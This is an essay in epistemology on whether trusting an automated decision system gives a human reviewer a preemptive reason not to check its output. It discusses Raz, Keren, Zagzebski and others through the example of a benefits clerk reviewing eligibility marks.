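# Does trusting an automated source exclude checking it? Preemptive reasons and oversight

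## What is a preemptive reason, and what counts as checking?

A preemptive reason is a reason not to believe or act on the basis of certain other reasons. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it to explain how an authority's directives bear on the people subject to them. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, later applied it to experts and other sources of information. Some hold that trusting or deferring to a source means letting its judgement replace one's own weighing of the evidence. This view creates a problem for any organisation that employs people to review an automated system's output, because a reviewer who trusts the system would then seem to have a reason not to review it.

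Suppose people send claims to a benefits office with payslips, tenancy agreements and statements about who lives with them. An automated system marks each claim eligible or ineligible, and a clerk reviews the mark before the office pays or refuses. She has come to trust the system after working with it for some time. When it marks a claim ineligible and the file is one click away, does she have a reason not to look for herself? A long queue would give her an ordinary reason, which she could weigh against the harm of a wrong refusal. The reason that interests Raz's followers would come from her trust in the system, and she would not weigh it against that harm in the same way.

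### Raz's two levels of reasons

Raz set out the distinction between first-order and preemptive reasons in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). A first-order reason bears directly on what to do or believe. For example, a payslip that shows an income under the legal limit is a reason to believe that someone is eligible, and a payslip from a second employer may be a reason against. When first-order reasons conflict, one compares their weights. A preemptive reason, which Raz also calls exclusionary, is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It excludes those reasons from the comparison, however weighty they are, rather than outweighing them.

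His example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is an arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours cannot settle a dispute over a broken fence, so they agree to abide by a third person's decision, and the arbitrator rules that one must pay the other. The ruling gives the loser a reason to pay. But the arbitrator should have reached it by weighing what the neighbours had been arguing about, such as who did the damage and what the repair cost. So the loser cannot weigh the ruling against his old arguments, since he would be counting those arguments twice. And if each neighbour went back to his own view whenever he disliked the outcome, the dispute would remain unsettled.

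Even here, the exclusion covers only the considerations that the arbitrator had to weigh. A bribe was not one of them, so the loser can complain about a bribe without reopening the argument about the fence.

The ruling gives the loser what Raz calls a protected reason, which is a first-order reason (pay) joined to a preemptive reason against acting on reasons that conflict with it. Arnon Keren notes in *Trust and Belief* that some philosophers, including Stephen Darwall, use "preemptive reason" for the combination. Keren uses the term only for the excluding part, which is safer because one part can be present without the other.

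Raz's account of legitimate authority rests on three theses:

- **Dependence.** An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- **Normal justification.** The normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him by following the directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
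- **Preemption.** The directive replaces the subject's own judgement about what she should do, in the summary that Himma (2007) gives in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me...*. Raz's own wording is a little narrower: the directive takes the place of some of the other relevant reasons.

In the benefits office, the dependence condition would require the marks to be based on income, residence and household, which determine entitlement, and not on, say, how much of the year's budget is left. The normal justification condition would require the clerk to decide more claims correctly by following the marks than by assessing the claims herself. If the system meets both conditions, and if a system can have authority at all, the mark replaces her own judgement on the claim.

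### From action to belief

Raz wrote mainly about what people ought to do, and at first he mentioned belief only in passing. He was more definite in a 2009 paper, where he wrote that someone who takes expert advice benefits from it only if she lets it preempt her own assessment of the evidence.

The clerk forms a belief, that the claimant is not entitled, and takes an action, refusing the claim. Her manager could order her to process every claim as marked, which would give her a preemptive reason for action but no reason to change her beliefs. Keren describes a similar case, in which a captain orders his sergeant to act as if he trusted a certain private. The sergeant can obey without trusting the private, and the clerk might likewise follow her manager's order while thinking the system hopeless. The epistemologists ask whether a source can give her a preemptive reason for belief.

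The idea changes somewhat when applied to belief rather than action. A practical authority can create a new reason. Once the state commands everyone to drive on the left, for example, everyone has a duty to do so. Keren argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that an expert cannot do the same for belief. If the expert had no good reason for what she tells us, her telling us gives us a misleading reason to believe it. The system's mark is like the expert's statement in this respect, because marking a claimant "ineligible" changes neither her circumstances nor the law, which determine whether she is entitled.

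The best-known version of preemption for belief comes from Linda Zagzebski. Her *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) restates a condition from her 2012 book. If an authority believes some proposition p, that fact is a reason for me to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to ..." and is not simply added to them. She offers two tests of whether someone is such an authority for me. On the simpler one, I must judge conscientiously that I am more likely to get a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out myself. The wording is about persons, and a marking system may well have no beliefs, but Zagzebski allows that a GPS navigation system can be authoritative for a driver.

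Suppose the clerk has read the file, which contains a payslip that points towards eligibility and a bank statement that points the other way. The mark is "ineligible". If she adds the mark to her evidence, it may count for a great deal, but the payslip still lowers her confidence a little. If the mark replaces her evidence, her belief rests on the mark alone. The payslip no longer lowers her confidence, and the bank statement no longer supports her conclusion, even though it agrees with the mark. Popowicz gives a numerical example in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*. An authority has a credence (a degree of confidence) of 0.78 in p, and my own reasons favour not-p. If I give those reasons any weight, I end up below 0.78, but if I let the authority's belief replace them, I end up at 0.78.

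On Keren's slightly different account, a trusted speaker gives her audience evidence for what she says and also a second-order reason not to form an opinion by weighing certain other evidence themselves. Zagzebski's condition concerns what a belief rests on once a person has it, so the clerk could read the entire file and still meet the condition, provided that her belief ended up resting only on the mark. One critic, Trent Dougherty, doubts that this is possible, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs close study. Keren's reason applies to the weighing itself, so it is closer to a reason not to open the file.

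The two versions may also differ in how much they exclude. Keren writes of "certain other evidence", while Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), takes Zagzebski's condition to cover all of a person's previous reasons on the question. The difference could matter to the clerk, because a reason that excludes only the documents the system has already processed might leave her free to use something the claimant told her at the counter this morning.

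Preemptionism is the view that an epistemic authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons. According to its main rival, the total evidence view, the clerk should weigh the mark together with everything else she knows, no matter how heavily the mark counts.

### Reliance, trust and deference

In everyday speech, people use "trust" for several attitudes the clerk might have towards the system, and only some of them seem to discourage checking.

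To rely on a source is to act or believe on the supposition that it is right. Someone who relies on a source can still take any precaution against error. In a story Keren repeats, Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, but they could also have owned a clock. One can even rely on a source one thinks poorly of, as when a person is so systematically confused that a listener can work out the truth from what he says. A clerk relies on the system in this sense if she passes most marks because they have usually been right, and opens a file whenever she has ten minutes.

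Trust is a special form of reliance, and philosophers disagree about what makes it special. Keren holds that a person who trusts sees the other's trustworthiness as a reason not to take precautions. Karen Jones describes trust as optimism about the other's goodwill and competence, and Richard Holton describes it as reliance together with a readiness to feel betrayed. A clerk could be fully optimistic about the system and still open every file, so checking is much harder to reconcile with trust on Keren's account than on the other two.

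Deference to an authority is stronger than trust, and Keren locates the difference in the force of the preemptive reason. When I trust a speaker, I may let her judgement replace my own weighing of the evidence, but it would not be irresponsible to weigh it after all. When I defer to an authority, I think it would be irresponsible to go by my own weighing. (Zagzebski prefers to write of what a rational person "should" do rather than of duty, but she sees no serious difference between them here.) When the clerk takes a claimant's word for how many children live in the claimant's home, she trusts the claimant but does not thereby treat the claimant as an authority whom it would be irresponsible to second-guess. If she treated the system's marks as authoritative, she would think it irresponsible to go by her own reading of a file, much as a patient with no medical training might think it irresponsible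 to overrule a surgeon.

### What an office might mean by checking

"Checking" is no more precise a word than "trust", and a reason against one kind of checking may leave another kind untouched.

The most obvious kind of checking is weighing one's own evidence. The clerk opens the file and works out from the documents herself whether the claimant is entitled. Keren regards this as the main precaution available to anyone who relies on another for a belief. How much it can add depends on what evidence she has. Popowicz contrasts a layman who listens to the physicist Peter Higgs with a patient who sees a doctor. Higgs already has any evidence the layman has, and most of it is irrelevant to particle physics. The patient, however, can feel symptoms that the doctor cannot. A clerk who rereads documents the system has already processed is closer to the layman, though her evidence is at least relevant.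 She is closer to the patient if she has learned at the counter that the second payslip comes from a job that ended in March.

An item check tests whether one particular output is right. The clerk can do this by weighing the whole file or by doing something narrower, such as adding up the monthly income again or telephoning the employer. Her purpose also matters, at least if Keren is right that an act is a precaution only when someone does it to guard against a risk. On that view, a clerk who goes through a file to train a new colleague is not taking a precaution against the system's mistakes, even though she reads the same pages.

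Usually the mark is already on the screen when the clerk starts. In a blind check, the office hides it until she has recorded her own decision. Keren describes two people who diagnose a patient this way. Each examines the patient and forms a tentative view before consulting the other, and both suspend judgement if their views differ. If they agree, that is some evidence that they are right, because neither can have copied the other. The two judges' errors may still not be independent, meaning that a mistake by one can make a mistake by the other more likely. For example, the clerk and the system may both misread the same smudged payslip.

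The clerk can also watch for signs of failure without asking whether any claimant is entitled. She might notice that a mark appeared before the documents had finished uploading, or that every claim from one housing estate has come back ineligible since Tuesday. Epistemologists call such information a defeater because it removes or weakens the support that a reason gives. Like the arbitrator's bribe, it concerns the source rather than the merits of the claim.

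A system audit examines how often the system is right, and on which kinds of claim. A supervisor might draw a sample of last year's claims, have experienced staff decide each one carefully, and compare their decisions with the system's marks. The results bear on whether a clerk should follow the marks at all, though they don't settle whether the claim now on her screen is correctly marked. Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises him on this point and takes "know" to mean forming reliable beliefs. An audit is the obvious way for a benefits office to form them. But somebody has to establish the right answer for each claim in the sample, which takes item checks, preferably blind ones, so an office where nobody ever opened a file could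 not audit its system this way.

Finally, the person affected can appeal. A claimant the office has refused can ask it or a tribunal to decide again, and she can bring documents that neither the system nor the clerk had. She need not trust the system, so even if the clerk's trust in it is a reason for the clerk not to open the file, it is no reason for her to accept the refusal. Appeals will mostly reveal wrongful refusals, since a claimant wrongly marked eligible has little reason to complain.

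## Does trusting a source mean not checking it?

The argument that trust excludes checking comes from Keren. He starts from the social theorist Jon Elster's idea that to trust someone is to lower one's guard, which means not taking precautions against her even though she could let one down through dishonesty or incompetence. Keren then applies this idea to belief. If one believes something on another person's word, one risks believing something false, and the main precaution is to weigh one's other evidence. So a reason to trust a speaker is a reason against weighing that evidence. Since a reason against using certain other reasons is a preemptive reason, Keren concludes that reasons for trust are preemptive.

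If the argument carries over to automated systems, the clerk's trust in the marks gives her a reason not to go through the payslips herself. But Keren writes about people and defends the steps of his argument mostly with cases about them.

### Keren's cases

Before going out on an errand, a shop owner switches on a security camera to watch an employee who will be alone with a lot of money in the till. She may believe that he is honest, feel optimistic about him, and be ready to feel betrayed if he steals. Keren says she still doesn't trust him not to steal, because she has taken a precaution against it. Leaving the camera off would not be enough for trust either, since she might be so nervous about the new employee that she forgot to switch it on. To trust him, she must see herself as having a reason to leave it off.

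This is persuasive about the camera but seems less so about some other precautions. Rock climbers often inspect each other's knots before leaving the ground, and few would say this means they distrust their partners. Keren could reply that their trust is incomplete, or that they are following a rule for everyone and not acting on a doubt about this partner. Still, not all philosophers accept that trust and monitoring exclude each other. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, cites cases from the philosopher Gordon in which one person seems to trust another while monitoring whether he complies. Viehoff thinks that what we should mean by "trust" is partly a choice, which we should make by asking what we need the concept for. If so, we can't decide whether the clerk should open the file just from the meaning of the word.

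Keren's second case concerns belief. A speaker tells us, "Take my word for it", and we do, without considering anything else we know. She can't then complain that we were right but should have looked at all the evidence first, because she would seem to be taking back her invitation. A second speaker, who gives us very good evidence for the same claim and only wants us to recognise it as such, can consistently make that complaint. Keren's explanation is that both speakers offered us evidence, but only the first also gave us a reason not to weigh other evidence.

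Such an invitation might come from the office, though not from the marking system. If managers tell clerks to take the marks as given, they can hardly blame a clerk for not opening a file, but they can if they present the marks as one piece of evidence among others.

In the third case, two doctors are diagnosing the same patient. Tim believes she has a certain disease only because Tom believes it, and Tom believes it only because Tim does. Once either learns why the other believes it, he can no longer believe it on that basis. According to Keren, this is because each has set aside his own evidence in favour of the other's judgement, so nothing about the patient supports either belief. Doctors who merely rely on each other can avoid the problem by examining her separately and then comparing their diagnoses.

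Richard Holton, who has a rival theory of trust, could instead explain the case by saying that Tim can't trust Tom about the diagnosis once he realises that Tom doesn't know it. Keren asks why Tim should conclude that Tom doesn't know it. Mutual reliance can sometimes give both people knowledge, so we need to explain why mutual trust can't. Keren thinks the explanation must be that people who trust disregard evidence.

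An office could create a version of this problem without noticing. Suppose the clerk accepts every mark as given, and the developer retrains the system each month on her decisions. The marks then come to depend partly on decisions that were themselves based on marks, so agreement between the two is weak evidence about the claimants.

Keren also thinks his account explains why people who trust someone tend to dismiss evidence against that person, yet often stop trusting once they look carefully at their grounds for it. Both facts make sense if trust involves a reason against taking precautions, because considering the evidence is itself a precaution. In his example, parents who have left their child with a babysitter hear something that raises a question about the care he is getting. They tell themselves that they can trust her and go back to the show they were watching. A person who is afraid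 of a small dog may also ignore all the times it did her no harm. But once someone reminds her of those times, she won't cite her fear as a reason to dismiss them, whereas the parents do cite the babysitter's trustworthiness as a reason to dismiss what they heard.

The parents' response may be reasonable when a child cries once. It is harder to defend when a clerk notices a run of strange refusals and tells herself that the system is trustworthy. Keren's account shows why a clerk who trusts the system would see its trustworthiness as a reason to stop thinking about the refusals, but that doesn't make it a good reason.

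### What else trust requires

A person can have a preemptive reason not to take precautions against someone without trusting them. In Keren's example, a captain orders a sergeant to act as if he trusted a private. If the sergeant accepts the captain's authority, he takes the order as a preemptive reason not to guard against the private. But he can obey without trusting the private, because his reason comes from the captain and not from anything he believes about the private.

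Keren therefore gives a partial analysis, which states conditions that trust must meet without claiming that they are sufficient. A trusts B to do something only if:

- A believes that B is trustworthy.
- Because of that belief, A sees herself as having a reason to rely on B without taking precautions against B's failing to do it.
- A acts on that reason, or at least is responsive to it.

The last condition allows for people who have no chance to take precautions. A clerk whose computer can't open the files can still trust the system if she would have been willing to leave them closed even if she could have opened them.

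The first condition is difficult for a machine to meet, because Keren understands trustworthiness as competence, goodwill and responsiveness to the other person's dependence. A marking system may be competent at marking claims, but it has no goodwill toward the claimants.

Trust also comes in degrees on this account. People can vary in how confident they are that someone is trustworthy and in how trustworthy they think she is. Both affect which precautions they see reason to omit and how strong that reason is. Keren adds that a person whose trust is incomplete may still respond, to some extent, to evidence that the person she trusts will let her down. So a clerk might trust the system enough not to check routine claims but still check those just over the income limit.

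### Trust without goodwill

Several philosophers have developed accounts of trust that apply to objects. On these accounts, trust still involves not checking, but it no longer involves goodwill. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that there is a distinctive form of trust in which we stop questioning whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope stops thinking about whether it is reliable, and someone who trusts an online calendar simply goes to the events it lists. In Viehoff's summary of the account, to trust something is to put it "outside the space of evaluation and deliberation".

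Nguyen's attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform with a second disposition to deflect questions about the first. The second resembles a preemptive reason, since both keep considerations out of one's deliberation. But a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and it need not give someone a reason to behave that way. The clerk may have slipped into passing marks without a thought after six quiet months. On Nguyen's account she may well trust the system, but Keren would ask whether she sees its trustworthiness as a reason not to look.

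The account also allows earlier checks. A climber can inspect her rope on the ground and then stop thinking about it on the wall, where worrying would only distract her.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, define "simple trust" partly by the absence of checking. A person has simple trust in something when they are willing to rely on it for a certain goal and plan to do so without deliberately gathering or processing further information about its capabilities. They call this gathering and processing "control". The person need not believe that what they rely on is trustworthy. A tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to his hotel can have simple trust, and so can an employee who has no time to look into a new colleague's abilities.

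They add a second kind, reflective trust, which is the belief that the system is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that are good reasons to rely on it without control. Trust is "paradigmatic" when someone has both this belief and the willingness to do without control. A new clerk who passes marks because she has been too busy to find out how good they are has only simple trust. On Keren's analysis, she would not trust the system at all, because she has no belief about its trustworthiness to give her a reason.

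A clerk who believes that the system is trustworthy but still opens every file has what Ferrario and colleagues call a deviant form of reflective trust. Their example is two coworkers whose countries have been at war. Each concludes from their past work together that the other is trustworthy, but neither can overcome an instinctive suspicion. But this doesn't seem to describe many reviewers. The clerk may check simply because a wrong refusal could leave someone unable to pay her rent.

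### Trust as a way of saving effort

Ferrario later revised this picture in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which treats trust as a measurable property of reliance instead of a separate attitude. Whenever someone relies on a system, she trusts it to some degree. Her trust falls as she devotes more resources to monitoring the system, including time, mental effort and other people's help. It rises with what she expects to gain by relying on the system, which depends partly on how confident she is that it will get things right.

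Ferrario illustrates this with Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob follows the system when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong, which Ferrario calls appropriate reliance. But to do this, he compares the system's documentation with the latest research, interrupts colleagues on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and gets a data engineer to build him a special interface. His colleagues rely on the system just as appropriately with far less effort, so their reliance is more efficient and involves more trust.

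The comparison assumes that we know how often each doctor was right to follow the system. Bob can't know this while he is looking at an X-ray, and Ferrario acknowledges that Bob would not need the system if he already had the right answer. The hospital can tell whether Bob's colleagues are efficient or careless only after somebody has established the right answers.

Ferrario also considers what happens when the hospital requires a series of checks. Bob has to carry them out however good he thinks the system is, but his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in its predictions. So high trust is compatible with a fixed amount of monitoring. This departs considerably from the earlier definition, on which a person with simple trust plans to do without control.

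Ferrario cites Keren among the philosophers who contrast trust with monitoring, and quotes Annette Baier's remark that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". But saving effort is an ordinary first-order reason for the clerk not to check, like a long queue, and it does not require the clerk to disregard the payslips. Someone could therefore accept that trust usually goes with less checking and still reject Keren's claim that trust supplies a preemptive reason.

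### Explanations nobody reads

People often want AI systems to explain their outputs and to be trusted by their users, but these aims may conflict if trust discourages checking. Many people think explanations help build trust. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, a 2023 paper in *Minds and Machines*, argues that the two aims require incompatible attitudes. For an explanation to improve their decisions, users must examine it critically, which requires a deliberative attitude. Trust in Nguyen's sense, which the paper adopts, requires them to set aside questions about the system's reliability.

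Suppose the office adds a line of explanation under each mark, and one claim is marked "ineligible: income from second employer takes total over limit". The explanation helps only if the clerk asks whether the claimant still has the second job. If she trusts the mark in the way Nguyen describes, she is disposed not to ask.

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi argue that explainability fosters trust only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy and if that belief leads people to monitor the system less. An explanation that meets this standard makes users less inclined to check the next output. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* asks whether explanations can still serve their purpose once users trust the system.

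In medicine that point may be some way off. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ferrario and Loi doubt that doctors are yet justified in trusting medical AI systems without monitoring them, even when the systems provide explanations. (They treat the public's trust in a doctor and an AI system working together as a separate matter.)

The conflict is real if the same person must trust an output and deliberate about it at the same time. Offices may not need anyone to do this. A clerk could study the explanations closely for her first three months and stop if they held up. She could also trust the system's addition of monthly income while questioning its findings about who lives with whom. In either case, the explanations she doesn't examine can't help her catch a mistake, so the conflict remains for explanations that are supposed to help with every decision. The 2023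 paper suggests that we may need to rethink what explanation and trust involve, or have different people do the trusting and the deliberating.

Explanations also have uses that don't depend on the clerk. A claimant can use one to contest a refusal, and engineers can use one to trace a malfunction. But trust may not require explanations. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) discusses a dispute between Baron and Fan. Baron thinks a sound inductive basis can make it appropriate to trust a system that nobody can explain, while Fan thinks opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. If Baron is right, an office with a good enough record of its system's past marks could trust the system without explanations.

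### When is it rational to lower one's guard?

Christoph Jäger objects to the argument from trust on the grounds that trust can be partial and that the argument does not show when it is rational to lower one's guard.

Keren already accepts that trust comes in degrees, so the first objection doesn't refute his account, but it does limit what we can infer from someone's trust in a source. If we learn only that the clerk trusts the system, we don't know which precautions she has a reason to omit, and we can't conclude that the mark should replace all her own evidence. Partial trust may not require preemption. Suppose she trusts the system a good deal but not completely, and so lets a contrary payslip lower her confidence a little. She might have a preemptive reason that covers only some of her evidence, but her behaviour is equally consistent with weighing the mark along with everything else,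 as the total evidence view recommends.

The second objection is more serious. Keren's argument is about what trusting involves, and people can trust unwisely. A man who hands his savings to a swindler and asks no questions has lowered his guard completely. He thinks he has a reason not to investigate, but we would hardly say he was right not to. Likewise, the clerk's trust can't by itself make it reasonable for her to leave a file closed.

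Keren in effect grants this. He says that his account does not by itself settle when trust is rational or when beliefs based on it are justified, and he thinks trust can be rational even when the belief based on it is unjustified. For example, a young man with no good evidence that his first love is faithful might still rationally trust her to be, because love could not flourish otherwise, but his belief that she is faithful would be unjustified. The clerk might also benefit from trusting the system, since it could make her working day more pleasant, but the claimant is owed a correct decision, so she needs a justified belief that the marks are reliable.

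Keren's rough idea about justification is that a person who trusts becomes less sensitive to her own evidence and more sensitive to the evidence of the person she trusts. In a separate book chapter, Keren uses this idea to answer the charge that trust is irresponsible. If the speaker's evidence is better than ours, we gain its support by setting our own aside. How much of our evidence her word preempts depends on the size of her advantage. An expert usually has more evidence than we do and is better at judging it, so her word preempts more of our evidence than the word of someone who just happened to have a better view.

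This defence depends on the source having such an advantage. The system may have one when it applies a complicated income rule to a complete file, but not when the claimant has just told the clerk something that no document mentions. If the clerk sets that information aside, she loses evidence and gains nothing in return.

Keren adds that the belief that a source is trustworthy can't rest only on trust. If I trust you because a friend vouches for you, I need some ground for believing my friend, and eventually a ground that is not trust. For the clerk, that ground could be an audit, so somebody has to examine cases before she can be justified in relying on the source without checking.

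### Trust, but verify

If Keren is right, nobody can completely follow the proverb "trust, but verify", because a person who verifies something as a precaution does not fully trust it, although she may rely on it heavily. An office that wants clerks to check every mark could therefore ask them to rely on the system without asking them to trust it.

The proverb makes better sense if the verifying comes first. Ferrario and colleagues say that past control is compatible even with paradigmatic trust. In their example, a project manager trusts a consultant after her company has spent time and energy assessing his team, but she must stop controlling the team on the task for which she now trusts it. Such an assessment can go out of date. Ferrario and colleagues point out that developers retrain many AI systems on new data, so the same person may get a different result at a different time. An office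 that tested its system in January may be using a rather different one by June, and its staff would then need new evidence that they can trust it.

One person can also trust a source while another checks it. A supervisor can have a sample of claims decided again without sharing the clerk's trust in the marks, and the clerk can keep trusting them despite the sample.

The clerk might even do both herself if the office orders her to open every file. Unlike the sergeant, who omits precautions under orders without trusting the private, she would carry out checks under orders while seeing no other need for them. The office would certainly be taking a precaution, but whether she would be taking one depends on her reasons for looking.

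Checking a machine also avoids one drawback of checking a person. Keren suggests that trust often fails to recover after an inspection partly because the person inspected may respond badly to the lack of trust, and the inspector can foresee this. The shop owner has to consider how her employee will feel about the camera, but the clerk can open a file without worrying that the marking system will mark the next claim less carefully as a result.

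## Should an authority's judgement replace your own evidence?

Keren's argument leaves open whether it is reasonable to lower one's guard. Raz and Zagzebski's track-record argument bears on this question, and it concerns accuracy rather than trust. If it works, a clerk who wants to get as many claims right as possible should let the system's mark replace her own reading of the file, whether or not she trusts the system.

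### The track-record argument

Raz considers someone who gives an authority extra weight but keeps her own judgement in play. She makes up her own mind about each case first. If the authority disagrees, she adds some weight to its side and goes with whichever side is then heavier. When she ends up following the authority, her rate of mistakes falls to the authority's rate. When her own view still wins, her rate stays where it was, which is higher. Raz concludes that she can do as well as the authority only by letting its judgement replace hers every time. Zagzebski applies the same reasoning to belief. In premises, the argument runs:

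1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. You cannot tell which of its judgements are mistaken.
3. So when your own view leads you to overturn one of its judgements, you will probably be replacing a right answer with a wrong one.
4. So you will be right most often if you let its judgement replace your own.

Premise 1 already supports part of the conclusion. If the only answers are "eligible" and "ineligible", then whenever the clerk and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. Claims on which they agree don't affect which of them is more accurate. So if the system is more accurate overall, it must be right in most of their disagreements. If it is right in 80 out of 100 disagreements, and the clerk overturns ten of those 100 marks at random, she will spoil about eight correct marks and correct about two wrong ones.

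But the clerk does not have to choose at random, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2. She could do worse than the system over a year's claims and still be right about the dozen in which she knew that a job had ended. Raz allows for this by assuming that no other relevant information is available, but his critics doubt that we can usually assume this.

Jennifer Lackey suggests that a layperson could improve on an authority's record by following the authority except when she is certain it is wrong. Keren suggests that the layperson suspend judgement in some of the cases where she and the authority disagree, which could bring her rate of false beliefs below the authority's.

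Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) refers readers to Bokros for a more detailed discussion of the argument. Bokros uses a formal model in which people have credences and want them to be as accurate as possible. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. The penalty for a credence of 0.9 is 0.01 in a true claim and 0.81 in a false one. An authority on a claim is someone I judge to have higher expected accuracy on it than I would have without following her. If I defer completely, I adopt her credence, whatever mine was before.

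In this model, suspending judgement means having a credence of 0.5, which carries a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the claim is true. Suppose an authority has a credence of 0.9, and nine out of ten such claims are true. The expected penalty for adopting that credence is 0.09, so suspending judgement would be worse. Keren's suggestion still makes sense if one counts only false beliefs, since a person who suspends judgement has no belief that could be false. An office could also make use of a suspended judgement, for example by passing the claim to a second clerk.

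Bokros replies to Lackey that someone who could reliably pick out the authority's mistakes would be better placed than the authority to judge those claims, so it would not be an authority for her on them. This saves premise 2, but only by making it true by definition. The clerk wanted to know whether to follow the system on all the claims in her queue, and she now has to find out for each claim whether she is better placed than the system to judge it.

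### Rejecting absurd judgements

Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor you have good reason to trust who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. Lackey argues that preemptionists can't explain why you may refuse, because if the doctor's judgement has replaced everything you know about pills, you have nothing left to make the advice seem crazy.

Grundmann replies in *Preemptive Authority* that you still have your own reasons. Preemptionists claim only that you should no longer rely on them, and reasons you should not rely on can still make something look absurd.

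It is harder to say what entitles you to act on that impression. Zagzebski answers that you can withdraw your judgement that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann thinks this relies on the reasons that the doctor's judgement has replaced. In his comparison, some widgets look red to you, but a trustworthy colleague tells you that they are under red light. You can't then argue that your colleague must be wrong because the widgets look so red. Given what your colleague told you, how red they look is no longer evidence of their colour.

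So Grundmann looks for reasons for doubt that the expert's judgement does not replace. You may know that other doctors disagree, that the advice contradicts itself, or that it conflicts with what another discipline has established. If you have no such reason, he accepts that you may have to believe something that seems obviously false to you. He points out that such things are sometimes true. If you add 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly round the equator, it will hang about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, although most people guess the gap would be close to zero.

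Bokros defends a view closer to Zagzebski's. On this view, the requirement to defer means that you can't both judge that someone is your superior on a question and reject her answer to it. You can comply by accepting her answer or by no longer judging her your superior. Bokros tentatively suggests giving up whichever you were less confident in beforehand, your judgement that she is your superior or your own view on the question. You might have been 99% sure that the doctor knew better than you on any medical question, but 99.9999% sure that you should not take 4,000 pills, so you would give up the first belief.

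Grundmann's comparison does not seem to rule this out. The widgets would look red under red light whatever their colour, so their looking red is not evidence that your colleague misled you. But a doctor who has made a mistake is far more likely to prescribe 4,000 pills than one who has not. A source's answer can therefore be evidence of how well the source is working. If the system marks a waiter's claim ineligible on the grounds that his monthly income is £184,000, the clerk may reasonably suspect, without a second opinion, that it has missed a decimal point.

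Lackey's other objection concerns people who choose the wrong authorities. Someone brought up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leader is more likely than she is to get at the truth. If his judgement replaces her reasons, it is hard to see how she could correct what he has taught her. Grundmann's outside reasons may not help, because in a thoroughly corrupt community she may never meet a dissenting expert. Jäger answers that such a leader isn't an authority if authorities must actually be better placed than their followers, but he admits that this doesn't help people who can't tell the difference. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* nevertheless partially defends a narrower thesis, on which a person may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

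### Agreement and understanding

Jäger's own objections in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* start from more ordinary situations. He argues that preemption gives especially bad results when a person already shares the authority's belief. Suppose the clerk works through a file, concludes that the claimant is eligible, and then sees that the system agrees. She would naturally take this as a sign that her reasons were good, but preemptionists tell her to stop relying on them.

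Katherine Dormandy gives this objection a probabilistic form, which Jäger reports. Suppose an authority believes p, and you have a further reason of your own for p. Suppose also that the authority's belief and your reason are consistent and logically independent, and that neither makes the other less probable. Then, according to Dormandy, p is more probable given both than given the authority's belief alone. If so, you give up support for p when you set your own reason aside.

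Dormandy and Jäger also object that a belief is better for resting on a good reason, and preemption removes that reason from its basis. Jäger calls this "epistemic regress rather than progress". Popowicz describes how Zagzebski could accept the loss. She thinks we sometimes have to choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all our reasons, and that we should then choose more true beliefs. This is a good answer if the two goals conflict, but Dormandy denies that they have to.

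A different objection is that replacing your own reasons with an authority's judgement can leave you without understanding. Teachers usually want pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than discard them all and accept the right answer. Jäger describes a "Socratic" authority who may not know the answer but can help someone sort out the reasons for and against it. A trainee who is only told that a claim is ineligible will learn little about how to assess the next one.

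Zagzebski's condition concerns only what a belief is based on, so the trainee can still study how the payslips bear on entitlement. The objection also doesn't show that her belief about this claimant would be less accurate. Bokros's model leaves out understanding because it measures only accuracy, and a claimant waiting for her rent would probably also want the office to consider only accuracy.

### Preemption as a defeater

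Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited form of preemptionism by treating the authority's judgement as an undercutting defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that your evidence doesn't properly support your conclusion, as the colleague's remark about the red light does. Other defeaters outweigh your evidence, as when a second witness gives you stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. Constantin and Grundmann argue that an authority's belief typically gives you reason to think that someone has evaluated your evidence better than you could, and that you should therefore stop relying on that evidence directly.

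Grundmann illustrates this with a pupil, Sara, who learns that according to Einstein it is not true that any two events are either simultaneous or not. All her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein knew about everyday experience too, and he was much better at working out what followed from it. Grundmann argues that Sara should not count her experience alongside Einstein's judgement, because her credence would then differ slightly from his and so would most likely be irrational.

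Grundmann says the argument works only if Sara has no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence Einstein hasn't considered, that he relied on considerations from outside physics, or that the same evidence rationally supports more than one answer. This thesis is much weaker than the one Zagzebski's wording suggests, because it still lets people use any evidence that the expert seems to have missed.

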